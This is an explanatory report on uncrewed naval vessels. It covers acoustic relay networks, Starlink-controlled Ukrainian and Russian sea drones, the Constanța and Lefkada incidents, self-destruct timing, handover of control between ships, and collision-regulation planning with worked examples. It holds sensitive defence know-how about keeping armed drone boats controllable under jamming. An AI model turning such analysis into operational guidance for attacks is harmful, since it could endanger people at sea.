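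The number of vehicles is another difficulty. *SafeDiver* (2025) used learning to position underwater and surface vehicles that relay messages for divers, with three, four or five underwater vehicles. Learning became less effective as vehicles were added. Xu and colleagues warn that late and partial messages leave the members of a group with different estimates of the situation, and they consider methods trained only in simulation weakly connected to real conditions. The difference between simulation and sea results in the La Spezia trial suggests that their caution is justified. A planner could reasonably use a learned method to suggest how to divide the work before launch, but should not yet rely on one to keep a group coordinated during a mission.

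### NEREUS and relays between vehicles

Most links in these trials connect one modem directly to another. The US Navy wants vehicles to relay messages so that two can communicate when out of each other's range. NIWC Pacific's *Networked Expeditionary Routing and Exchange for Undersea Systems (NEREUS)* (2026), a notice of 3 February, asks companies for a prototype that adds networking and routing (choosing which vehicles or sensors should pass a message along) to acoustic equipment the Navy already uses. The network is meant to connect uncrewed vehicles with fixed and moving sensors over wide areas, mainly for warfare under water and on the seabed. DefenseScoop's *Navy eyes extended subsea network to link up its arsenal* (2026) relates the project to the Navy's plan to spread its sensors and weapons over many vessels, which makes them harder to target.

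The notice calls for mature technology and demonstrations in the laboratory and at sea. Researchers have demonstrated parts of this before. Schneider and Schmidt report that in August 2011, a group from four laboratories used three underwater vehicles, a surface vessel and two research ships to pass images along a chain of acoustic links. For several days in 2012, a Wave Glider relayed messages between a mooring and a ship beyond acoustic range, using satellite for part of the route.

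Relays make message loss worse unless each one checks for lost messages and resends them. If every link delivers 80% of messages, a message crossing three links arrives 51% of the time. With up to three independent attempts per link, 98% arrive. The extra attempts take up time on the shared channel, and each relay reveals its position when it transmits. Routes are harder to maintain when the relays move. The La Spezia team could fix its routes in advance because its three vehicles stayed in a stable arrangement, but NEREUS would have to find new routes as vehicles travel, surface or fail.

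## Controlling surface craft by satellite and preparing for its loss

A vessel at the surface can carry a satellite antenna, so an operator hundreds of kilometres away can steer it live, which no acoustic link allows. Ukraine's sea-drone campaign relies on this kind of control. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Ukraine's boats often look like speedboats without seats, cost close to $250,000 each and are primarily remote-controlled. The two best-known types are Magura and Sea Baby, which comes from the country's security service.

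### Steering by video

A camera on the boat films the water ahead, and an onboard computer compresses the video. A terminal on deck sends it to Starlink, SpaceX's network of close to 10,000 satellites, which relays it to the operator's screen. Steering and throttle commands return by the same route. Russia has no equivalent for controlling boats beyond the horizon, according to The Maritime Executive's *Russia is Fitting its Drone Boats With Illicit Starlink Terminals* (2026).

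Starlink suits this work partly because its satellites orbit low. Before an operator sees a boat respond, signals must travel between Earth and the satellite four times, twice for the command and twice for the video. This takes 7 milliseconds with a satellite about 550 kilometres up. With a traditional communications satellite at 35,786 kilometres, it takes 0.48 seconds, in which a boat at 42 knots covers 10 metres. Compressing the video and sending it through ground networks add further delay in both cases.

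The best public evidence of this equipment comes from boats that went astray in 2026. One that fishermen found in Greece had a camera at the highest point of the deck and a Starlink terminal next to it, according to The Maritime Executive's *Greek Fisherman Find Ukrainian Drone Boat in the Ionian Sea* (2026). Another, which reached a Romanian port, had a camera platform at the stern, a Starlink terminal forward and a row of antennas along each side (The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026)).

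The evidence for backup links is weaker. Some of those antennas may belong to a second radio, but a photograph cannot show what they were for or whether the boat could switch between links on its own.

The boats can plausibly also travel between waypoints when the link drops, since this takes only a GPS receiver, a compass and an autopilot, but photographs cannot confirm it. According to VietNamNet's *Khoảnh khắc xuồng không người lái Ukraine bắn hạ UAV Nga* (2026), a newer Ukrainian boat, the Sargan-3000, has motion sensors and optical navigation that keep it on course when an opponent jams GPS. This is a wartime claim about a weapon, and the article gives no test results.

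Both sides are also trying to control long-range boats through fibre-optic cable, which an opponent can't jam. The Maritime Executive notes that the engineering problems remain unsolved. A boat would have to unspool cable for the whole trip without snagging or breaking it.

### What to do in the first minutes

A fast boat needs to treat its link as lost much sooner than an underwater vehicle does. If a boat at 42 knots waits five minutes to do so, it travels 6.5 kilometres with no one steering. If it slows to 5 knots after two seconds without a valid signal, it covers about 800 metres in the same five minutes while the software tries another link. The boat can then take one of the fallback actions described earlier, such as waiting outside traffic or returning. However, slowing down near an enemy ship makes the boat an easy target, so a commander may order it to continue. In that case, the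 commander must decide before launch what the boat may do when it arrives.

A second link helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. Suppose the satellite link is down 1% of the time and a backup radio 5%. If the failures are independent, both are down 0.05% of the time, or about 22 minutes a month. If jamming also blocks both at once 0.5% of the time, the total rises to about four hours a month. A third link that the same jammer can block would barely reduce that total.

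### Depending on one supplier

In August 2025, a global Starlink outage left two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour during a test. MarineLink's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters report based partly on internal Navy documents, says the outage cut communications and halted the test. In a current of 0.5 metres per second, a boat with its engine stopped drifts 1.8 kilometres in an hour. That may be acceptable in a test area, but in a shipping lane or within range of enemy guns, the Navy could lose all 24 boats in that time.

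Starlink can also perform poorly without failing completely. During tests in April 2025 with several boats and flying drones, it struggled to carry all the data the operators needed. A Navy safety report concluded that relying on Starlink "exposed limitations under multiple-vehicle load". The report also criticised radios from Silvus and a network system from Viasat, so buying from several companies had not solved the problem. In the weeks before the August outage, intermittent Starlink connections disrupted another series of tests, and the cause was not immediately clear.

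Live video uses most of the capacity. Suppose, for illustration, that the satellites above one patch of sea can accept a total of 40 megabits per second from the boats there. If each boat sends 3 megabits per second of video, 13 boats fill the link. If the boats steer themselves and send only positions, status and detections at 20 kilobits per second, the same capacity serves 2,000 boats. An operator could still request video from one boat at a time. A fleet that outgrows its link therefore has some of the same reasons as an underwater fleet to let its vessels make more decisions themselves.

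A supplier can also decide where the service works. Reuters has reported that Musk unexpectedly switched off Starlink for Ukrainian troops who were trying to retake territory. In a better-known but disputed account, Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk described him ordering engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea in 2022 as Ukrainian sea drones approached the Russian fleet. Isaacson later corrected this, writing that Starlink had not been covering the area and that Musk had refused a Ukrainian request to extend coverage there.

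Operators can find out in advance whether the service covers an area by sending a terminal there, but no test before launch can protect them from a supplier who changes the coverage boundary during the mission.

Russia lost access to Starlink on a larger scale. Its forces had been using terminals obtained through third parties, but in February 2026 SpaceX began allowing only registered terminals to connect in the region, as Ukraine had wanted. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's Defence Ministry, said Russia had built working sea drones by mid-2025 and planned to use them widely in 2026, but the block derailed those plans. He said Russian engineers tried other communication systems, but these either failed or were unreliable near the Ukrainian coast (Khomenko (2026), in *Losing Starlink Broke Down Russia’s Plans for Black Sea Drone Fleet Campaign*).

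The block was only partly effective. In June, Beskrestnov reported that Russian boats had attacked the Odesa region, each carrying an illicit Starlink terminal. Ukraine said it destroyed all the boats. According to The Maritime Executive, some Russian units were paying Ukrainian civilians to register terminals for them.

In September a Ukrainian Navy spokesman said that none of Russia's sea drones had reached a target that season, according to Focus' *Розстріляли й відправили на дно* (2026). He did not say how Russia controlled them. The evidence comes almost entirely from Ukrainian officials and does not distinguish the effect of the block from that of Ukraine's defences. Still, it suggests that a navy whose boats were designed around one network may need months to replace it.

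Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a research organisation in Washington, thinks Starlink's benefits outweigh the risk of an outage. It is cheap and commercially available, and it works almost everywhere, so "you accept those vulnerabilities", he told Reuters. The network's size also makes it hard for an opponent to destroy. A rival system would probably have had more gaps over those months, and the boats would have stayed in harbour while their operators waited for one.

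Clark's argument works well for a boat that can stop safely for an hour. It is weaker for armed boats or boats in traffic if the whole group stops or malfunctions at once. Planners can rely on Starlink and still rehearse its loss by switching off the terminals during a test and seeing where the boats go.

### A collision with a different cause

Some failures of remote-controlled boats do not start with the satellite link. In July 2025, during another US Navy test off California, one boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit it on the starboard side, vaulted over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic had built one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies the other. Weeks earlier, a BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while under tow and capsized the support boat, throwing the captain into the water.

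A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and outside autonomy software. A second satellite terminal would probably have made no difference, because the faulty communication was between pieces of software. The moving boat needed a way to detect an obstacle and stop, and the boat under tow needed a switch that disconnected its engine from the software. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris, which supplied control software for some of the boats. The Pentagon did not respond to questions about the cause or the pause.

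### The boat in a cave at Lefkada

On 7 May 2026, fishermen found an attack sea drone in a sea cave on the Greek island of Lefkada, moving in circles with its engine running. Greece's defence minister, Nikos Dendias, said five days later that it was certainly Ukrainian (Gatopoulos and Cook (2026), in *Greece says attack sea drone found on island is Ukrainian*). Kyiv officially denied this, according to Souliotis and Maltezou (2026), in *Greek probe finds suspected Ukrainian sea drone lost course after malfunction*. The Greek newspaper To Vima published further details from experts and unnamed sources, but several of these details conflict with other accounts.

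| Question | Conflicting or partial answers |
|---|---|
| Model | Magura V3, according to The Maritime Executive; Gatopoulos and Cook quote naval experts who say only that it resembles a Magura |
| Explosives | Detonators but no explosives (The Maritime Executive); 100 kilograms, which the Greek navy blew up (To Vima) |
| Power | Batteries (To Vima); investigators were studying its fuel level (Souliotis and Maltezou) |
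| Stored data | No record of its route (To Vima); metadata, and some encrypted data still to decode (Souliotis and Maltezou) |
| Launch point | A mother ship in the area (To Vima); a ship or the shore, though probably not as far away as Libya (Souliotis and Maltezou) |

Greece's public broadcaster also reported that the authorities had destroyed an explosive charge, which supports To Vima's account. The Maritime Executive published its article the day after the find, when less was known. A recovery crew should assume that a boat of this type is armed until specialists have checked it.

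No public account establishes that the operator lost the link. Greek security sources believe that a technical fault made the boat lose its orientation before it could reach its target. A failed compass, a jammed rudder or an order to wait in one place could make a boat circle even with a working link.

Whatever the cause, neither a person nor an onboard fallback had stopped the engine. A simple limit might have worked, such as cutting the engine after, say, 20 minutes without moving more than a few hundred metres from one spot, unless the boat had been ordered to loiter there. This would have made the boat safer to approach but would not have disarmed it. If the engine had stopped outside the cave, the boat would have drifted unlit in a busy waterway between Greece and Italy.

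### The explosion at Constanța

More is known about the link in the next case. On the afternoon of 4 June, Ukrainian forces lost communications with four Sargan-3000 boats near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast. The boats had been heading for the eastern Black Sea, and the operators could not reconnect. Ukraine told Romania this in an official answer that Libertatea's *Ucraina a răspuns la întrebările României despre explozia dronei la Constanța* (2026) describes along with Romania's own timeline of the next day:

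| Time on 5 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 06:20 | Romania's maritime coordination centre tells the navy about an object floating near berth 78 in Constanța |
| 09:54 | Ukraine's navy warns Romania about the four boats and gives the period in which they will self-destruct |
| 10:27 | One boat explodes at berth 78, with no casualties |
| About 11:00 | Border police report that a coast guard vessel has seen a second explosion outside the port |
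| About 13:00 | Merchant ships report two more explosions at sea |
| 14:35 | Romania ends the response after confirming the loss of all four boats |

Ukraine said Russian electronic warfare most likely caused the loss of control. The loss of communications is well established, at least by Ukraine's account, but jamming remains an inference.

If the official times and position are right, the boat cannot have drifted all the way to Romania. Ukraine's navy said at first that one of its vessels had lost control and ended up near Romania, and press reports described it as drifting. The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Blames Jamming as Drone Strays into Romanian Port and Explodes* (2026) reports that officials found the boat at about 05:50. Even if Ukraine lost contact at noon the day before, the boat covered 250 kilometres in under 18 hours, an average of about 7.5 knots. In that time, a current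 of 0.5 metres per second would have carried it 32 kilometres, and a strong wind might have doubled that.

The engine must have run for much of the journey. The boat was heading east when contact failed but then went roughly west, so it didn't simply hold its last course. It may have been following a fallback route back to the western Black Sea, perhaps with false GPS signals pulling it off track, or it may equally have had a steering fault. These are guesses, and Ukraine did not say in its published answer what the boats were set to do without a link.

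Other guesses circulated that day. The Maritime Executive reported speculation that the boat had used automated targeting to seek out Russian energy infrastructure and had found Constanța's oil terminal, a few hundred metres away. It also reported, as unsubstantiated, a claim that Russia was deliberately redirecting Ukrainian boats towards NATO countries. The boat had passed through a channel about 240 metres wide and an 18-metre gap before a floating pollution barrier caught it three nautical miles inside the harbour. This looks like deliberate steering, but an unsteered boat with its engine running could also have reached the berth by chance.

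The *Ukraine war situation update* (2026) from ACLED, an organisation that tracks conflicts, left open whether a deadline or a remote signal set off the explosion. Ukraine's later answer points to a deadline, since operators needed the link to cancel the self-destruct order and had lost that link. The order was probably meant to stop Russia from capturing a working boat after contact was lost, but losing contact also meant that no one could cancel the order.

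A planner can set the timer so that the boat cannot reach anyone else's coast first:

t < d / v

Here t is the time between losing contact and self-destruction, d is the distance to the nearest foreign coast, and v is the boat's top speed. VietNamNet lists the Sargan-3000's speed as up to 55 knots. At 55 knots, it would cover 250 kilometres in just under two and a half hours. The boat at Constanța exploded more than 16 hours after Ukraine lost contact. A two-hour timer would have kept it away from Romania but also destroyed boats whose links might have returned in the third hour.

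Cutting the engine would allow more time, because a stopped boat in a current of 0.5 metres per second drifts only 30 kilometres in 16 hours. Near Sevastopol, however, it would drift within reach of the Russian navy, so Ukraine had a reason to keep it moving. The boat could have moved away from the Russian-held coast for an hour, then stopped and destroyed itself soon afterwards. It would still have endangered passing ships for longer than the hour that the 1907 Hague rule allows a drifting mine, if that rule applies to such a boat.

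Romania's defence minister asked that boats launched in the Black Sea be set to self-destruct in a safe zone outside Romania's areas of interest if they end up there for any reason. This location-based limit is sensible, but it works only if the boat can determine its position, and jamming may block GPS as well as the control link. The boats should therefore have a time limit as a backup.

Romania also asked for a permanent technical channel between the two navies. Marica's *Constanța Port drone explosion* reported that Ukraine's foreign ministry had described its warning as timely. The warning came at least 15 hours after contact failed, three and a half hours after Romania's coordination centre reported the object, and 33 minutes before the blast. It was still useful, because Romania's navy immediately told the teams at the berth to leave.

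An earlier warning that gave the number of boats and the time they would explode could have shortened the search. Officials cleared more than 1,300 people from beaches because they did not know how many boats there were (McGrath and Ghirda, 2026, *No one hurt in maritime drone explosion*). Anyone launching an armed boat can prepare this message beforehand and send it as soon as the waiting period ends.

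### Near the Neptun Deep gas project

Romania destroyed three drones, two aircraft and one boat, near its Neptun Deep offshore gas project in August. The first two were Gerberas, Russian-made aircraft found floating at sea on 11 August about 90 nautical miles from Constanța. Navy divers blew them up (The Kyiv Independent's *Romanian military destroys 2 Gerbera drones found in Black Sea*). Gerberas are largely wood and foam, so they float and can drift for tens or even hundreds of kilometres (Portal Obronny's *Rosyjskie drony zdetonowane w pobliżu platformy wiertniczej*, 2026). These two may have come down after an attack on Ukraine and drifted there. No one has shown whether they lost a link, ran out of fuel or were aimed at the gas project.

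The boat appeared on 20 August, a few hundred metres from the gas works. An F-16 fighter disabled it with cannon fire, and a ship's crew finished destroying it. Digi24's *Momentul în care drona din apropiere de Neptun Deep este distrusă* noted that the defence minister, Radu Miruță, first said in a post that the boat carried explosives, then removed the claim. He later confirmed that there were explosives on board, according to MarineLink's *Romanian Fighter Jets Destroy Marine Drone Near Neptun Deep Project* (2026).

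This time, Romania used the new channel to ask Ukraine whether the boat was Ukrainian. Ukraine officially answered that it was not, and the minister announced this the same day. Romania's president blamed Russia, but the minister did not name an owner (Rushton (2026), in *Romanian military destroys suspected Russian sea drone in Black Sea*).

It is not known whether this boat had lost its link. The Romanians stopped an attack if someone was steering it towards the platform, or removed a hazard if it was out of control. An observer a few hundred metres away cannot easily tell which is happening, and with several hundred people on the platform, the Romanians had little time to find out. An owner whose boat strays near a platform should expect the people there to treat it as an attack.

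### Passing control between ships

Control of boats and ships working in a group can also end because the controller is gone. Seahawk's deployment with the Theodore Roosevelt carrier group makes this a practical problem. The carrier left San Diego in late September 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026), or on 8 October, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*.

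Leidos, which makes Seahawk, says in Seapower (2026) that the vessel can keep control through alternate communications paths and has followed its waypoints without GPS. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026) explains that the alternate paths take over if the main link fails. Both are the manufacturer's claims, though the second describes a test. Neither addresses the loss of the controlling ship. If the crew with authority over Seahawk have abandoned their ship, no one is aboard to use the backup link, even if it works perfectly.

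Shephard's *Who commands the uncrewed systems when the mothership goes down?* (2026) raised this question in November. The Navy has not answered the question in its announcements about the deployment or released any details of how Seahawk is equipped for it. Seahawk had no weapons when it was delivered in 2021, but the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, invited an audience to "imagine having more guns out there".

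USNI News' *Navy ‘Hell Hounds’ Squadron Crafting Missions for Small, Lethal Drone Fleet* (2024) describes crews learning to operate small boats from both the shore and ships. At the squadron's founding, Vice Admiral Brendan McLane said that the commander on the scene keeps the freedom to act within the commander's intent. The Navy still had to work out how to program that freedom into a boat and how much to leave to an operator.

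Galdorisi, a retired captain, writes in *A Concept of Operations for Achieving a Navy Fleet of 500 Ships* that the Navy does not yet have even a basic concept for using uncrewed vessels. The need for one is growing with the uncrewed fleet. Fletcher (2026) reports in *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* that the Navy went from four small uncrewed surface vessels to hundreds during 2025.

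A routine handover can work in four steps. The ship in control offers the vessel to another ship, which accepts. The vessel confirms the new controller to both ships, and the first ship stops sending orders only after that confirmation. If the first ship sinks, no one can make the offer. The vessel then needs the same safeguards as a group of underwater vehicles that loses its leader: a list of successors, a waiting time and a number for each period of control. Each ship on the list should also have its own codes.

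Choosing the waiting time is difficult because a sunken ship and a jammed one look the same to the vessel. If it changes controller after 30 seconds, a short burst of jamming could leave two crews each believing they are in charge. If it waits an hour, it may no longer be near anyone who can take over. The distance at which two antennas can exchange ordinary line-of-sight radio signals is roughly:

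D = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

D is in kilometres, and h₁ and h₂ are the antenna heights in metres. With one antenna at 10 metres and the other at 30, the range is 36 kilometres. If the vessel stops when it loses its controller and the rest of the group continues at 20 knots, it will be out of radio range in under an hour. After that, a successor would need a satellite link, a relay aircraft or a ship that turned back. A limit of about ten minutes would leave the group 6 kilometres away, close enough to take over by radio.

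The strike group may also switch off its transmitters to avoid detection. The vessel would then receive nothing from its controller, even though the controller is safe. If its orders treat this silence as the loss of the controller, it may start radioing for a successor and reveal the group it is supposed to protect. The group has to tell the vessel beforehand how long the silence will last and where to meet afterwards.

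The successor list should also separate the authority to steer from the authority to fire. A destroyer's crew may be able to keep Seahawk clear of other ships at a few minutes' notice without knowing which targets the previous commander had approved. Passing on only the authority to steer would keep the vessel moving with the group, and any weapons it carried would stay locked until a fully informed commander took charge.

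## Avoiding other ships without a crew

An uncrewed surface vessel still has to keep clear of other ships when it has lost contact with its controller or its commander has ordered radio silence. It must follow the 1972 collision regulations (COLREGs) of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. IMO's *COLREG* (2026) applies them to "all vessels upon the high seas" and in connected waters, with no exception for vessels without a crew.

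In most encounters between two vessels, the regulations require one, the give-way vessel, to keep clear. The other, the stand-on vessel, must hold its course and speed so that the give-way vessel can predict its movements. Software can usually work out these roles from positions and courses, but it has more trouble applying terms in the regulations such as "early", "safe" and "proper".

### What the rules require

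The table summarises the main steering rules from the U.S. Coast Guard's published text. Starboard is a vessel's right side, port is its left, and the beam is the direction straight out to either side.

| Rule | What the vessel must do | What software can compute | What calls for a seaman's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, look-out | Watch and listen at all times, using all available means | Position and speed of objects on radar | What a light, horn or radio call means, and what the sensors may be missing |
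| 6, safe speed | Be able to stop within a suitable distance | Stopping distance at each speed | What distance suits the traffic, weather and sensors |
| 7, risk of collision | Assume a risk if an approaching vessel's bearing barely changes, or if in doubt | Bearing and passing distance | Whether the data are good enough to rule out a risk |
| 8, avoiding action | Act in good time, make a change others can notice, and pass at a safe distance | Passing distance after each possible manoeuvre | What counts as good time, noticeable and safe |
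| 13, overtaking | Keep clear of a vessel when coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind its beam | Angle of approach | Very little |
| 14, head-on | Turn to starboard, as the other vessel must too | Angle between the two courses | How nearly opposite the courses have to be |
| 15, crossing | Keep clear of a vessel on the starboard side, and avoid crossing ahead of it | Which side the other vessel is on | Whether circumstances allow it to avoid crossing ahead |
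| 16 and 17, give-way and stand-on | Act early and substantially if giving way; otherwise hold course and speed at first | Whether the other vessel has turned or slowed | When it is clear that the other vessel will not act |
| 18, priority | Under engine power, keep clear of vessels that are out of control, restricted by their work, fishing or sailing | Which vessel has priority, once it knows their types | What type of vessel the other one is |
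| 2, responsibility | Depart from the rules if necessary to avoid immediate danger | Whether every permitted manoeuvre ends in a collision | Which departure is safest, and when to make it |

Terms such as "safe distance" have no standard numerical definition, according to the *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), so designers have to supply the numbers. The review also cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which human crews' breaches of the collision regulations were the largest contributing factor.

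Rule 6 ties a vessel's speed to how far away it can detect things. Suppose an uncrewed boat's cameras can pick out a small wooden fishing boat at 500 metres. The uncrewed boat would cover that distance in 28 seconds at 35 knots, or in two minutes at 8 knots. A designer can measure how quickly it stops in calm water, but the right speed also depends on waves, darkness and how many small boats are nearby.

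Rules 7, 13 and 14 each specify what a vessel must assume when in doubt, which suits software well. If a vessel's sensors measure its approach at 20 degrees behind another vessel's beam, plus or minus 5 degrees, it might be crossing or overtaking. Under Rule 13, it must assume that it is overtaking and keep clear.

Under Rule 17, the stand-on vessel must first hold its course and speed. It may act once the other vessel is clearly failing to give way, and it must act once the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision alone. Software can only estimate when that last point has come, because it depends on how sharply the other vessel can turn.

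The stand-on role also disappears in fog, because Rules 11 to 18 apply only to vessels in sight of one another. A vessel that detects another by radar alone must itself assess the risk and act in good time, generally without turning to port for a vessel ahead of its beam. The software must therefore check whether the vessels are in sight of each other before it assigns roles.

Rule 2 is the hardest to program. A planner can treat it as a last resort: when every permitted manoeuvre fails, it searches for the safest forbidden one. An experienced sailor may recognise the danger much sooner, for instance by noticing that a yacht's sails are flapping and its skipper is too busy to look up.

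### A crossing encounter

Suppose an uncrewed vessel is heading north at 12 knots. A cargo ship 3 nautical miles east and 3 nautical miles north of it is heading west, also at 12 knots. If neither changes course, they will collide in 15 minutes. The cargo ship stays on the same bearing, north-east, which is the warning sign in Rule 7. The cargo ship is on the uncrewed vessel's starboard side, so the uncrewed vessel must give way.

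Planners compare manoeuvres by the closest point of approach (CPA), the smallest distance the two vessels will reach if neither changes course or speed again. If r is the ship's position relative to the uncrewed vessel and v is its relative velocity, then:

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

CPA = |r + vt|

Here t is the time until the closest point. With distances in nautical miles east and north, r is (3, 3). After a 30-degree turn to starboard, the uncrewed vessel moves at (6, 10.4) knots and the ship at (−12, 0), so v is (−18, −10.4). The closest point comes after 12 minutes, when the ship is 1.1 miles away, 0.55 miles to the west and 0.95 miles to the north.

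| Manoeuvre | CPA in nautical miles | Time until CPA | Passes the ship | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15 minutes | Collision | No |
| Turn 15 degrees to starboard | 0.6 | 13 minutes | Astern | Doubtful; close, and easy to miss |
| Turn 30 degrees to starboard | 1.1 | 12 minutes | Astern | Yes |
| Turn 60 degrees to starboard | 2.1 | 10 minutes | Astern | Yes, but with a longer detour |
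| Turn 30 degrees to port | 1.1 | 20 minutes | Ahead | No |
| Slow to 6 knots | 1.3 | 18 minutes | Astern | Yes, but the ship may not notice |

These figures don't account for the time each manoeuvre takes. A 30-degree turn to port gives the same passing distance as one to starboard, but it takes the uncrewed vessel across the ship's bow, which the vessel should avoid under Rule 15. A planner that compares only distances would rate the two turns equally.

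If the uncrewed vessel waits 10 minutes before turning, the ship is only a third as far away, and the same turn gives only a third of the passing distance. A 60-degree turn then makes the vessels pass only 0.7 miles apart, closer than if the uncrewed vessel had turned 30 degrees at the start.

The cargo ship has to hold its course for the manoeuvre to work. If it turns 30 degrees to port just as the uncrewed vessel turns 30 degrees to starboard, they will again be on course to collide, in 11 minutes. Under Rule 17, a stand-on vessel in a crossing must, if the circumstances allow, avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side.

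### How a planner chooses

One method is to rule out every velocity that leads to a collision. *VORRT-COLREGs* (2021) defines the velocity obstacle of another vessel as the set of all velocities at which the uncrewed vessel would eventually collide with it if the other vessel kept its current velocity. The planner treats the other vessel and a safety margin around it as a disc, and rejects any course and speed for which the relative velocity points into that disc.

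In the crossing, a safety margin of 1 mile around a ship 4.24 miles away spans 13.6 degrees on either side of its bearing. Because both vessels travel at 12 knots, this rules out all headings within 27 degrees of north, so the 30-degree turn is just enough.

*VORRT-COLREGs* uses a disc around each vessel with a radius equal to the vessel's length. For a 41-metre vessel like Sea Hunter and a 200-metre cargo ship, the two radii add up to 241 metres, so a turn of only 4 degrees would count as safe. The turn would avoid a collision by less than 300 metres, and no one on the cargo ship's bridge would notice it. A planner that follows Rule 8 needs a much larger margin and a minimum size of turn.

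The velocity obstacle does not produce a whole route. *VORRT-COLREGs* therefore combines it with a rapidly exploring random tree, which builds a path by extending branches towards randomly chosen points.

A planner that uses weighted behaviours, like MOOS-IvP, would also choose a starboard turn here if its weights favoured a larger passing distance and penalised crossing ahead of the other ship. Unlike a velocity-obstacle method, it might let the vessel pass inside the margin to save time.

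Either kind of planner may recalculate its choice every second, which can produce the series of small course changes that Rule 8 warns against. A vessel that turns 5 degrees, then 5 more, then back 3 confuses the crews of nearby ships. Once the planner has chosen a substantial turn, it should hold that course until the other vessel is past and clear, unless a new danger appears.

### Adding a third vessel

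Now suppose a tanker is 3 miles west and 3 miles north of the uncrewed vessel, heading east at 12 knots. All three vessels will reach the same point in 15 minutes. The uncrewed vessel must turn for the cargo ship on its starboard side but hold its course for the tanker on its port side. These duties conflict because the rules assign them for two vessels at a time.

A 30-degree turn to starboard is a good choice for the uncrewed vessel here. It takes the vessel past both ships at 1.1 miles even if neither reacts. If the two ships also turn 30 degrees to starboard, as they should, the uncrewed vessel passes each of them at 2.1 miles and they pass each other at 3 miles.

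Slowing to 6 knots would be slightly better if both ships held their courses, because the uncrewed vessel would pass them at 1.3 miles. But the tanker has a duty to give way, and if it turns 30 degrees to starboard while the uncrewed vessel slows, the two pass only 0.3 miles apart. A planner that assumes other vessels will hold their courses would not predict this close pass.

Some planners predict the outcome of each option before choosing one. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026), a review, describes a method that simulates the hazards of each candidate manoeuvre and accounts for the regulations. It also covers planners that learn by trial and error. A learned planner may work well in crowded water, but its designers may struggle to explain why it turned, which matters after a collision.

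The planner in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) records its role with each vessel separately. In one simulation, it met five moving vessels, one of which ignored the rules, and at one point it had head-on, give-way and stand-on duties at the same time. In another, two vessels suddenly made dangerous manoeuvres close by, and the planner switched to an emergency state. Simulations can test how a planner handles conflicting duties, but they usually supply the position of every vessel, which real sensors may not.

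### Sea Hunter's trials and voyages

Sea Hunter began as a project of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to build a vessel that could follow submarines for long periods. Its path planner came from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center (NREC). According to NREC's *Path Planning for Autonomous Vessel*, the software combines radar, laser and camera data with charts, decides which COLREGs situation applies and then chooses an action. NREC considers these collision regulations less well defined than road traffic laws. It wants autonomous vessels to behave like crewed ones so that they don't confuse other ships.

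The main contractor, Leidos, tested the system on a 32-foot work boat before Sea Hunter was ready. ON&T's *Leidos Completes At-Sea Testing of Prototype Maritime Autonomy System* gives the company's figures of about 26,000 simulation runs and 101 scenarios in 42 days at sea. The software kept the boat more than 1 kilometre from another vessel in head-on, crossing and overtaking encounters. Defense Mirror's *Leidos Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel Completes Sea Testing* (2014) dates the company's announcement of the tests to November of that year.

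Each of those scenarios involved only one other vessel. Leidos left tests with several vessels, or with one that behaved aggressively, for later. A kilometre is only 0.54 nautical miles, and staying that far away does not prove that the boat turned early or passed on the correct side. In a separate test, the boat went through narrow channels and avoided ships it met by chance. This is better evidence of how it handled surprises, but Leidos does not say how many ships there were.

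When DARPA christened Sea Hunter in April 2016, its engineers acknowledged that the vessel could not recognise the lights, shapes and sounds that the regulations use, or tell a sailing boat from a motor vessel (Benecki, 2016, *DARPA Christens (Mostly) Autonomous Vessel*). If a yacht under sail had approached from its port side, Sea Hunter would have treated the yacht as a motor vessel that had to give way, and held its course. The yacht would also have held its course, since Rule 18 gives it priority over a vessel under power.

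Sea Hunter also couldn't understand calls on VHF radio, which crews use to arrange how they will pass. A human operator aboard did all this. Scott Littlefield, DARPA's programme manager, said crews would remain an interim solution while contractors worked on sensors to identify lights and shapes, which they planned to install in 2017.

A Leidos spokesman argued that the vessel could operate safely in the open ocean without this knowledge by staying well away from everything. This approach is reasonable if the vessel detects others early and has room to avoid them. It would not work in a busy strait, which the spokesman said was outside the project's scope, and it might fail if radar missed a small yacht.

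Sea Hunter later passed harder compliance tests in realistic conditions, and DARPA handed it to the Office of Naval Research for further development, according to Shephard Media's *DARPA transfers ACTUV prototype to ONR*. The article does not say whether those tests required the vessel to recognise lights and shapes.

In January 2019 Leidos announced that Sea Hunter had sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back without a crew, though people from an escort vessel briefly boarded it to check its electrical and propulsion systems. The company says software controlled the 2026 passage to San Diego, but people may still have been aboard. Both voyages are good evidence of endurance but weaker evidence of collision avoidance, because a vessel can cross hundreds of miles of open ocean without meeting another ship.

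Ten years after the christening, most autonomous navigation systems still cannot evaluate sounds or VHF calls, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships* (2026). A vessel in fog may therefore miss the horn of a ship that its radar has not detected. The vessel's operator can listen through a microphone, but only while the communication link works.

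### Scoring compliance

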